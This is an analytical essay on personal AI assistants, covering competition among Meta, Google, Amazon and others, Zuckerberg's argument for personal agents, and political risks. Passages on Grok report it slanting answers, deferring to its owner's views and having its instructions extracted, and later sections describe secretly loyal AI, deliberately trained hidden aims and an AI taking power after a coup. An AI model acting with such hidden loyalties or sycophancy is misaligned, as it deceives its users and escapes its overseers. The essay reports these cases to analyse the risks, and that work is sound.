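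The best measure of a company's control would be the share of people's decisions that pass through its assistant. That share still seems small for every assistant, so the companies are competing for control that none seems to have yet. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* describes shopping through agents as rare, with most people using them for research and then choosing for themselves. In a 2025 forecast cited by Herrera, the bank Morgan Stanley expected agents to account for 10% to 20% of American online shopping by 2030.

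### What favours the large companies

Developing a leading model costs a great deal before anyone uses it. A model that cost $5 billion to develop would cost $5 per user for a company with a billion users and $500 per user for one with 10 million. Zuckerberg has written that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, but even a two-month lead is extremely valuable because people want the most advanced model. Copying therefore keeps several rivals close to the leader only if they can afford to keep spending.

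A company can also offer an assistant without developing its own model. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind Siri, on Google's Gemini. Apple still decides what Siri remembers and which apps it can open, and can run the software on its own devices and servers. But Google's training choices will influence Siri's answers. There may therefore be many more assistant brands than model developers, and a bias in one model could appear in several companies' assistants.

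An assistant that comes with the phone also has an advantage, because nobody has to look for it. In the US government's case against Google over its search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google could not sign exclusive distribution deals for Gemini or its search engine. He let Google keep paying for placement but later limited default contracts to a year. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Under Mehta's terms, a phone maker can take Google's money for Gemini and still install a competitor, and rivals can bid for the default position every year. However, the company that earns the most from each user can bid the most, and that may well be Google again.

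Access to mail and calendars is a less visible advantage. Muse can connect to Gmail, but Google runs Gmail and offers Gemini Spark, so Meta depends on a competitor for much of what Muse knows. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms, could limit this advantage. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings under the act to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. It is also examining which chatbot companies may obtain Google's search data. Neither measure would cover everything an assistant needs, but both rest on the principle that a platform can owe its competitors access.

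Memory that users can take with them would reduce lock-in. In the example above, if Nadia could bring enough notes for the rival to start at four hours a month instead of two, she would make up her loss in three months rather than ten. European law already gives people a right to a copy of their data, and Anthropic lets new users paste in a summary of themselves written by their old provider's chatbot. But that summary may leave out the most useful parts, such as which reminders work on Nadia. An export would also send a second company whatever the first had recorded about Owen.

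A new assistant can learn much of what the old one knew about a user by reading the same inbox, so users don't need to export that information. Lock-in is probably strongest for people who tell their assistant things they never put in an email. People can also use two assistants at once, which is easy while Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all competing for users. That protection against lock-in could weaken once most people have chosen one, because companies usually offer the best terms to customers they haven't yet won.

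### Amazon keeps the agents out

Even a large assistant needs other companies' websites, and those companies can refuse it access. Amazon tried this first against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued in November 2025 under anti-hacking laws. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), a judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

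On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, which communicates directly with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back its next steps. The court therefore found that the user was accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's help. It also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

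The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), and they left other kinds of claim open. In September, the court refused to change its decision. The case continues. A judge removed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

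The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, and in September Amazon blocked Muse. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. The court's reasoning may not help Meta much, because Muse browses from a computer in Meta's cloud, which makes it harder to argue that only the user is accessing Amazon.

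Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and could access and keep customers' information. Meta replies that it stores passwords securely and that Muse can use them without seeing them, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon has some basis for asking agents to identify themselves. Its own Buy for Me service, which shops on other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

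But money is part of the dispute. Herrera puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product can skip the adverts. By late November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss letting Muse back in but had not reached a deal. Search results and advertising were two of the main issues. Jassy has said publicly that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

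The block could reduce concentration, because it stops Meta from becoming the way into every shop, or increase it, because it favours Amazon's own assistant, which always has access. Herrera's sources expect any agreement to need approval from both chief executives, and a start-up with six employees is unlikely to be able to negotiate at that level. If large shops admit only the assistants that can pay or bargain, their refusals will eventually protect a few big providers from smaller ones.

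The terms of a deal matter to users too. Amazon could reasonably ask Meta to make Muse show Amazon's adverts or keep Amazon's product ranking. Either concession would let Muse users shop at Amazon again, but would also give Amazon some influence over what their assistant recommends.

### Meta closes WhatsApp

Meta is on the other side of a similar dispute in Europe. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Meta then banned them, leaving only Meta AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026). It later offered to readmit them for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain.

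WhatsApp has more than three billion users. Meta argued that rivals didn't need it, because people can find AI assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices, as AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reports. ChatGPT's size gives this argument some support, since OpenAI has other ways to reach people. The argument is weaker for a small company that would have to persuade people to install another app. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected both this argument and Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the ban.

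In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and objected that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. The case falls under the EU's ordinary competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act. Regulators rarely issue temporary orders, but the Commission feared that competitors might have to leave the market before the investigation ended.

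The order restores the arrangement that existed before January and doesn't require Meta to build anything new. Rivals get back a place where users can talk to them, but not the access to a user's messages that Muse can have. The order therefore helps them find users but does little to help them learn about those users.

Each of the largest companies now controls something the others want. Google has Gmail and Android, Apple has the iPhone, Meta has WhatsApp, Amazon has its online store, and OpenAI has the most widely used chatbot. This makes it hard for any one of them to take over the market, so a small group of winners seems more likely than a monopoly. It also means a newcomer may need permission from several of them.

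### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg has a theory of why personal assistants will spread power instead of concentrating it. He sets it out in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, about a month before Meta launched Muse. By *superintelligence*, he means AI with abilities beyond those of humans. His main argument has four steps:

1. People have different values, and history shows no single objective answer to what makes a good life.
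2. A single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. If a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, or if it controlled itself, the results would be worse for everyone else. People with competing interests keep each other in check.
4. Everyone should therefore have a capable personal agent that pursues that person's goals rather than those of the company that made it.

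He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he expects trials to be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better help.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second is true of a system that imposes one way of life on everybody, but a single system could also help different people live differently. It would still need rules for conflicts between them, as Zuckerberg says, but so would a society with billions of agents. People who disagree about values already settle disputes in shared courts, and we don't usually think their disagreements require separate ones.

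His warning about concentrated control is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the first two steps. Even people who agreed about everything would have reason to fear a company they couldn't challenge. But this warning also applies to Meta. If it supplied everyone's agent, billions of agents would come from a single provider. In the court example, both lawyers would work for the same firm, which could change how both argued and, unless encryption prevented it, see both sides' strategies.

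The 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic shows how quickly one company's decision can reach hundreds of millions of people. Independent assistants would make different mistakes, so a user who got odd advice could check it against what a friend's assistant said. If both assistants used the same model, they might give the same odd advice, and the users might take the agreement as confirmation. According to Herrera, Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Meta wants "billions of Muses in a network" working together. That could be very useful for arranging a dinner, but agents that cooperate through one company's network are not the competing powers that his third step requires.

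Zuckerberg partly anticipates this objection in his essay. He wants there to be several leading AI companies whose models have different values, and he promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. He also says Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. These are worthwhile steps, but a private mode doesn't limit how Meta trains or updates the agent, and the board's review of release safety doesn't cover how Muse ranks hotels. He acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and a founder with that much control can usually replace the directors meant to restrain him.

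Zuckerberg also expects the market to keep agents loyal, because people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests. He even claims that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the problem of aligning them with individuals will have been solved. That would follow only if people noticed when their agent was working against them, and most participants in the ebook experiment didn't.

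Equal access may not last either. Meta promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Zuckerberg says the auction will keep prices as low as possible and direct computing power to the uses that people value most. But auctions measure value by what people will pay. In a lawsuit between a tenant and a property company, both might have a superintelligent AI lawyer, but the company could buy far more computing power for its own.

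404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* dismisses Zuckerberg's vision of the future as mainly good for Meta. He has an obvious interest in his conclusion that power will favour individuals if Meta leads and institutions if its competitors do. That is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. A more serious problem is that he presents only two options, a closed elite or wide distribution. Governments could also let many companies offer agents while requiring independent audits and making providers liable for harm, and neither measure would put superintelligence in a few hands.

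### Is it safe for everyone to have one?

The essay's other weakness concerns misuse. If a billion people have highly capable agents and one in ten million of them wants to cause a disaster, that is 100 people. Giving everyone else an equally capable agent helps only if they can defend themselves in time.

Zuckerberg thinks that if everyone has strong cybersecurity tools, the tools will usually find and repair weaknesses faster than criminals can exploit them. He also expects the police and other defenders to have more computing power than attackers. He proposes giving the government early versions of new models so it can strengthen important systems before the public gets access.

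This is plausible for software that its owners can update quickly. It is less convincing for a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment, and least convincing for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Zuckerberg calls for humility about biological risks and admits there are few precedents. He would put more effort into controlling dangerous materials and speeding up new treatments, and would adjust if harmful examples appeared, but in a pandemic that could be too late.

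He replies that restricting powerful AI creates another danger, that a few companies will keep the best models for themselves and nobody will be able to check them. He is right that restriction has a downside. But most of what a personal assistant does, such as booking rooms and answering mail, doesn't require expertise in dangerous biology. A provider could give everyone a loyal and capable assistant while withholding a few abilities, so the case for wide access to assistants is stronger than the case for wide access to everything a superintelligence could do.

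### What open weights change

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. If a company publishes them, other people can run the model on their own machines and modify it. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer at the same time as the essay, and said it would do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. An assistant also needs memory, connections to other services and instructions about how to behave, so publishing these weights does not make the Muse assistant itself open.

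Open weights give users protection against some of the problems described so far. A provider can't secretly update a copy of the model that runs on Nadia's computer, read what she tells it or take it away. She, or someone she trusts, can see the instructions the software gives the model. Small companies can build assistants on open models without paying to develop their own, which weakens large companies' advantage. They can also compete to host these models for people who don't want to run them themselves, although those people then have to trust the host as their provider.

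A user's computer limits which models she can run on it. If each weight takes up half a byte after compression, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes. The most private assistant will therefore often be less capable than the one in a large company's cloud, and most people may prefer the cloud assistant because it is more convenient.

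Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal everything that went into them. If training taught a model to flatter people or prefer certain brands, every copy will do so until someone notices and retrains it. Companies can stop publishing new weights, which would leave users with old copies behind as other models improved. Meta promised in its essay to "resume releasing some open source models", so it had already paused once.

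The same independence is a disadvantage for safety. People can remove an open model's restrictions to misuse it, and the company that released it can't recall it after finding a dangerous ability. This is a modest concern for a small model that sorts email, but a serious one for a model that could help design a pathogen.

Open weights don't guarantee access to other companies' services either. An assistant on Nadia's own computer still needs permission to read her Gmail, and Amazon can refuse to serve it. But it has a legal advantage over Muse, at least in the western United States. The Ninth Circuit decided that the user was the one visiting Amazon, partly because Comet worked through the user's own computer, and that reasoning applies even better to an assistant that runs entirely on that computer.

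## Could control of assistants become political power?

A provider that can make its assistant favour one hotel can also make it favour one party. The argument that this could give someone lasting political power has five premises:

1. Many people will rely on assistants for what they learn and decide.
2. Whoever runs an assistant can change it for all its users at once.
3. Such changes will move people's beliefs or choices.
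4. Nobody will notice the changes, or nobody will be able to correct them.
5. Whoever gains influence this way can use it to keep control.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance of being true ($0.8^5$). At 60% each, it would have about an 8% chance. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

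Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which he ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments. He says that some of them are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and could "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He concedes that this is an awkward warning for the head of an AI company to give.

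A company or its owner could use an assistant this way, and so could a government that controls the company, or an AI system with aims of its own. They would face different obstacles. An owner needs employees who either cooperate or don't find out. A government can order the company to do it if no court will stop it. An AI system would need aims that persist across conversations and that its developer hasn't detected. Most of the real evidence concerns companies and governments.

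### Who asks an assistant about politics?

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A provider's political reach would therefore vary widely between countries.

Someone who uses an assistant only to write code or plan dinner gives its provider little influence over her vote. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, said they got news from chatbots each week. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. They also found in an experiment that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the web, so relying on an honest assistant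 can be sensible.

These figures predate assistants that work without being asked. Claude Duet, for example, writes its user a morning briefing. If Nadia reads a similar briefing instead of a newspaper, her assistant determines whether she hears about a corruption inquiry, even if she never asks it about politics.

People who follow politics closely also have newspapers, friends and other assistants, which makes it harder for any one source to mislead them. People who hear about politics only from an assistant may be less likely to vote. Those who do vote may have weaker party loyalties than most, so the assistant could influence them more easily.

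### What happened when Grok changed

Grok is the assistant of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It also answers questions publicly on X, his social network. Its political behaviour caused several controversies in 2025:

| When | What Grok did | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| February | Followed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Users got it to reveal its instructions within days |
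| 14 May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects | Users saw the replies within hours |
| 8 July | Praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks | Users saw the posts the same day |
| 9 July onwards | Looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions | Programmers watched its searches, within days of the new model's release |
| By mid-July | Gave more right-wing answers to over half of a set of political questions | The New York Times tested different versions and published the results in September |

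xAI blamed the February and May changes on people who had altered Grok's instructions without permission. After the May episode it published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. It said that the faulty update behind the July posts had been live for 16 hours. These cases are strong evidence that whoever runs an assistant can change it for everyone at once. In February and May, all it took was a small edit to the instructions.

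A provider may be able to push an assistant's politics in a general direction without being able to decide how it answers each question. The Times also found that about a third of Grok's answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, although Musk had complained publicly about its left-wing answers.

Grok looked up Musk's opinions, apparently without being told to. According to xAI, when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. An owner's views can therefore influence an assistant's answers without anyone deciding that they should.

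People noticed the most offensive replies within hours, but those replies were bizarre and many were public. The Times needed a planned test to measure the subtler shift. Nadia's assistant answers her in private, and she can't easily compare its answers with what it would have told her last month. The table also can't include changes that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show how quickly people would catch a careful change.

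### Thirty thousand voters

Take an illustrative electorate of 10 million people, all of whom vote. Suppose 40% of them use one assistant, a quarter of those users discuss the election with it, and 3% of those who discuss it switch sides because of its answers. That makes 4 million users, 1 million people who discuss the election and 30,000 who switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 60,000 votes. As a share of the electorate, this is

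$$2 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.03 = 0.006$$

or 0.6 percentage points.

A shift of that size decides only a close race. If the margin had moved 0.6 points towards the loser in every state, Al Gore would have won the 2000 American presidential election. In 2016, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan but still lost the election. In 2020, Donald Trump would have won Arizona and Georgia but narrowly lost Wisconsin, which he needed to tie in the Electoral College.

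The 3% is the weakest number in the calculation. In experiments before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of around 10 points. Most people who move 4 points will still vote the same way. An assistant that had to hide its aim would need to argue less forcefully, which would probably weaken its effect. But it would have months to work instead of a few minutes.

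The effect would have to accumulate to decide more than close races. Suppose another 30,000 people switch every month. If 40% of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next, roughly as in the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total levels off at 50,000 switched votes, or 1 point of margin. If 80% survived, it would level off at 150,000, or 3 points. A competing assistant used by 20% of the electorate that leaned equally hard towards the other party would cancel half of the original 0.6 points.

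An assistant could also change who votes. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed voting messages to about 60 million American users as part of an experiment, and the researchers estimated that these led some 340,000 more people to vote. Facebook did not choose recipients by party, but an assistant's provider could remind only the likely supporters of one candidate. Each extra voter would add one vote to that candidate's margin, while a voter who switched from the opponent would add two. But the reminders wouldn't need to persuade anyone, and each recipient would see only a helpful message.

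### The weak evidence from Cambridge Analytica

Many people believe data-driven manipulation has already decided elections, and they usually cite Cambridge Analytica. This British consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Only about 300,000 people had installed the app, and most of the others were their friends, whose position was much like Owen's. The company claimed it could predict people's personalities and tailor political adverts to them. Before the 2016 election, the company worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump.

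The data collection was a real abuse, but there is little evidence that the profiling changed votes. Britain's data protection regulator ended its investigation in 2020 and found that the company had mostly used common methods and that some of the company's staff doubted their accuracy. Cruz's campaign used the personality profiles and lost, while Trump's campaign said it hadn't used them.

Ordinary campaigning also has small effects. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on people's choices in general elections. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they support and have heard the arguments. An assistant would face the same voters, but it would have an advantage because they may not see it as a campaigner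 and may have asked for its opinion.

Fears about AI in the 2024 elections also proved exaggerated. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no clear evidence that AI-generated content had changed the result of the British, French or European elections that year. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. These findings are reassuring about fake videos and posts, but neither check would have detected a slant in private conversations. Muse went on sale only eight weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, so we can learn very little from past elections about assistants that know their users well.

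People who did whatever a fluent stranger suggested would have been easy to exploit throughout human history, so we should also expect people to have some resistance when a machine tries to talk them into important decisions. That resistance may weaken if people come to trust an assistant as they would a friend after years of use.

### If people notice, can they correct it?

A political slant might be easier to notice than the bias in the ebook experiment, because party supporters look for unfairness, while few readers look for bias towards a particular novel. Rival companies and journalists also have good reasons to test an assistant for political bias.

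However, noticing political control of an assistant doesn't help people who can't do anything about it. In 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service after they criticised the Communist Party. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users quickly saw that it wouldn't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the American company Perplexity could release a retrained version without this censorship a few weeks later, but people using DeepSeek's own service in China still got the censored one.

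The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that Amodei thinks autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, strategic advice from AI, and years of personalised propaganda. An assistant with a long memory would be an obvious way to deliver that propaganda. Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defence, except in ways that would make them more like autocracies.

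Democratic governments can also influence assistants, usually by less direct means. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only what the government buys, but it could still affect the public's assistants, because a company may prefer not to maintain a separate model for its biggest customer. Someone in government must also decide what counts as neutral. A president who wanted to influence everyone's assistant might have more success with purchasing rules like these than with an openly political law, which the courts could strike down.

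*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could see a loss of influence coming and still fail to prevent it. For example, people might use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would spend some of those profits on changing policy and public opinion. The paper also argues that cultures take time to develop "antibodies" to new risks, as people slowly learned to be wary of spam, and that AI could create new forms of influence faster than people learn to recognise them.

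Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. In his view, they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history suggests there would be conflict, organised resistance and reversals. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they think it would fail. But the response to Grok supports Jedlička's objection, since xAI faced public criticism within hours and changed its practices.

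Jedlička compares beliefs about AI to a rumour that a bank will fail, which can ruin a sound bank if enough customers act on it. His argument suggests that the losing side in a close election might similarly blame a popular assistant that had treated both parties fairly. Because the provider can't easily prove what its assistant said in millions of private conversations, the accusation could damage trust in the result even if it was false.

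### From influence to control

Owners of popular services have already tried to use their reach to protect themselves. In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to force the sale of TikTok, TikTok urged its American users to call their representatives. Calls flooded congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to none, and it became law the following month. An assistant's owner could do this less conspicuously, for instance by having it describe a proposed AI law in slightly worse terms to everyone who asked. But the TikTok case shows that reaching millions of users doesn't guarantee power over a government, and that an obvious attempt to use that reach can backfire.

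Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them. A leader who could replace those people with obedient AI systems would no longer face that constraint. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state controls AI that surpasses human experts in political strategy, persuasion and law. He wins large majorities with targeted messages, watches the population, prosecutes opponents selectively and eventually dissolves the legislature.

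Besides persuasion, that scenario involves surveillance, selective prosecution and a cyberattack that the leader blames on a foreign power. Its systems are also far more capable than those available when Forethought published the report. The scenario is therefore evidence that persuasion could contribute to a seizure of power, but not that control of an assistant would be enough.

The Forethought scenario most relevant to assistants involves a small number of users, the military personnel of one country, most of whom have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it and makes it tell every user at once that a coup has wide support and has already succeeded. According to Forethought, coups often succeed by creating this impression, because people don't want to resist if they think they will be alone. The assistant only has to mislead some officers for a few hours about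 what the others are doing, and correcting the lie the next day might be too late. This is easier than changing the minds of 30,000 people, as the election example required.

The same danger could arise without hacking if an assistant had a secret loyalty, Forethought's term for an AI system that appears to serve its users or institution but actually serves somebody else. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to arrange this, since they control how the company develops its systems. It considers this very difficult to do unnoticed with current systems, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. It would be easier if AI did that work instead of employees.

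The best objection to the fifth premise is that influence is hard to keep. Persuasion fades, users change assistants, and a government that wins an election must face another. Forethought's answer depends on the leader using a temporary advantage to remove the institutions that could later take it away. This has happened without AI, as there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to the report, and elected leaders have sometimes dismantled the checks on their own power. Forethought argues that AI could make this possible even in countries where coups have been rare.

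### An assistant with its own aims, or nobody's

An AI system that sought political power for itself would have some of the same opportunities as a corrupt owner. It could, for instance, tell users things that made them less willing to restrict it. Forethought also considers a would-be dictator who unknowingly relies on AI with hidden aims. His coup might succeed, but the AI could then take power from him.

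Researchers have deliberately trained models to hide an aim until the models can act on it, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces an assistant with secret political aims. The Grok cases aren't evidence of this either, since xAI's instructions, its updates or the model's guess about what xAI wanted can explain them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could happen without a conspiracy or an AI system seeking power. They think economies, states and cultures broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to educate and listen to them. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to do so, even if elections continued.

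They make a similar argument about culture. In the past, an idea needed people to spread it, and an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to die out with their communities. If assistants choose, summarise and increasingly write what people read, an idea could spread because AI systems handle it easily, whether or not it benefits people. Users might enjoy more books, music and advice than ever while having less influence over how their culture develops, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

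This account is coherent, but its largest assumption is that AI will replace most human labour and thought. If people remain necessary to the economy, they keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Personal assistants could weaken people's political judgement without making those people economically unnecessary, so the spread of assistants alone wouldn't confirm the argument.

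### How bad would it be?

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, and they include a dictatorship that nobody can remove. A tenth of the world is about 800 million people, fewer than use ChatGPT each week. One company could therefore reach enough people to cause a catastrophe, although reaching people is very different from harming them. A stolen election in a country of 10 million would be a disaster there, but it would meet neither definition unless the effects spread.

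For an existential catastrophe, people would also have to lose the means of undoing what had happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose meaningful control, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. A country whose citizens let assistants manage their money, news and voting research has taken the first step, but it can still reverse course if those citizens can change assistants, replace the government and rewrite the rules.

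People who study AI risk were discussing persuasion as a possible route to catastrophe by 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Some of them expected a modest decline in how well societies reason rather than mass mind control. They worried that political and religious movements would use persuasive AI to keep their members and recruit new ones, making each group more rigid and less able to cooperate with the others. Such a decline would do the most harm during a crisis that required cooperation, such as a war, a pandemic or a dangerous advance in AI. This version of the argument is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to win an election or keep control, but it is also harder to test because many other things affect how well a society reasons.

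## Could assistants protect people from influence instead?

Nadia is still frightened by a past burglary. An assistant with that information could use it to sell her the more expensive of two insurance policies, or to protect her. Suppose an insurer's chatbot sends her three true facts about local break-ins. Her assistant could read both policies, tell her that the cheaper one also covers burglary, and remind her that she tends to decide too quickly when burglary is involved. An ordinary spam filter couldn't give that reminder, because it has no information about what frightens her.

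Most of the ways an assistant could defend its user are mundane. It could compare forty offers instead of three, find the cancellation terms in a contract, haggle over a bill, or turn down extras at the checkout. People could do all of this themselves if they had the time.

Warning people about manipulation is harder, because most messages are honest. Suppose Nadia's assistant screens 1,000 messages, of which 20 are manipulative. If it catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones, it will warn her 67 times, and only 18 of the warnings will be correct. She would probably start to ignore them. An assistant with a good user model could warn her only when a message targets a known weakness and the stakes are high. That would reduce false alarms, but the assistant would also miss more manipulation.

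### An agent that represents one side

Whether an assistant does any of this depends on whom it works for. Kapoor and colleagues compare a lawyer, who should represent one client, with a matchmaker, who mediates between two people. They describe today's big platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms on which everyone else can deal. A *platform agent* would continue that arrangement while knowing the user much better. An *agent advocate* would act only for its user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

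An advocate could visit a social network for its user and bring back what she wants to see without the adverts or the tracking. It could combine several feeds, or run a group chat across messaging services that don't connect with one another, which would make it easier to leave any of them. It could also decide whether an article is worth a few cents, which currently takes a reader more effort than the article is worth. Kapoor and colleagues hope that advocates could also organise users to act together against a platform, which rarely happens now because it takes so much work.

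They accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that builds advocates could later turn them into platform agents for profit. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They think agents have a better chance because an agent can work across existing services, so people don't all have to move to a new one at once. Amazon's block of Muse shows how much this depends on services letting agents in.

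The claim that advocates, given suitable safety rules, are a Pareto improvement on platform agents seems too strong. Adverts pay for many free services, and if advocates removed the adverts, people who couldn't afford a subscription might lose those services.

Platform agents would also protect their users from some people. Meta has good reason to make Muse reject fraudulent sellers, since fraud would discourage people from shopping with Muse. It is doubtful whether Muse would protect users from pressure by Meta itself or by a business that pays Meta.

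### Choosing what to read

Social media recommender systems predict what people will click on from their own and others' past clicks. This favours large companies that can watch many people. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) proposes "Attention Guardians", agents that would learn what a user values by discussing it with her. A guardian wouldn't need her behavioural data, because a language model can understand a post by reading it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) adds that language models can explain what they have inferred about a user, which older recommenders struggle to do.

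Researchers have since proposed agents that act as a "shield" between a person and an existing recommender (*iAgent*, 2025) and agents that let users customise their recommendations (*AgentRecommender*, 2026). With such an agent, Nadia could ask for ten minutes of news a day and nothing designed to make her angry. A system that learned only from her clicks might infer that she likes stories that make her angry.

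But a guardian that understood her this well would still have a detailed model of her and would decide what she sees. It would be safer than the feed it replaced only if its owner had less reason to misuse that power.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that an AI can correct people's beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence chosen for each person. A control group talked to an AI about something else.

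The conversations reduced belief by about 20%. With a fall of that size, someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would drop to 64, so most believers probably became less sure without giving up the theory. The effect was still there two months later, and it occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The conversations also slightly weakened belief in theories that hadn't come up. In September 2026 the researchers corrected their data, and the main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190, but the estimate is still about 20%.

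A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The effect lasted much better than that of the political persuasion described earlier, possibly because a person who has heard a good answer to her main piece of evidence can remember that answer when the subject comes up again.

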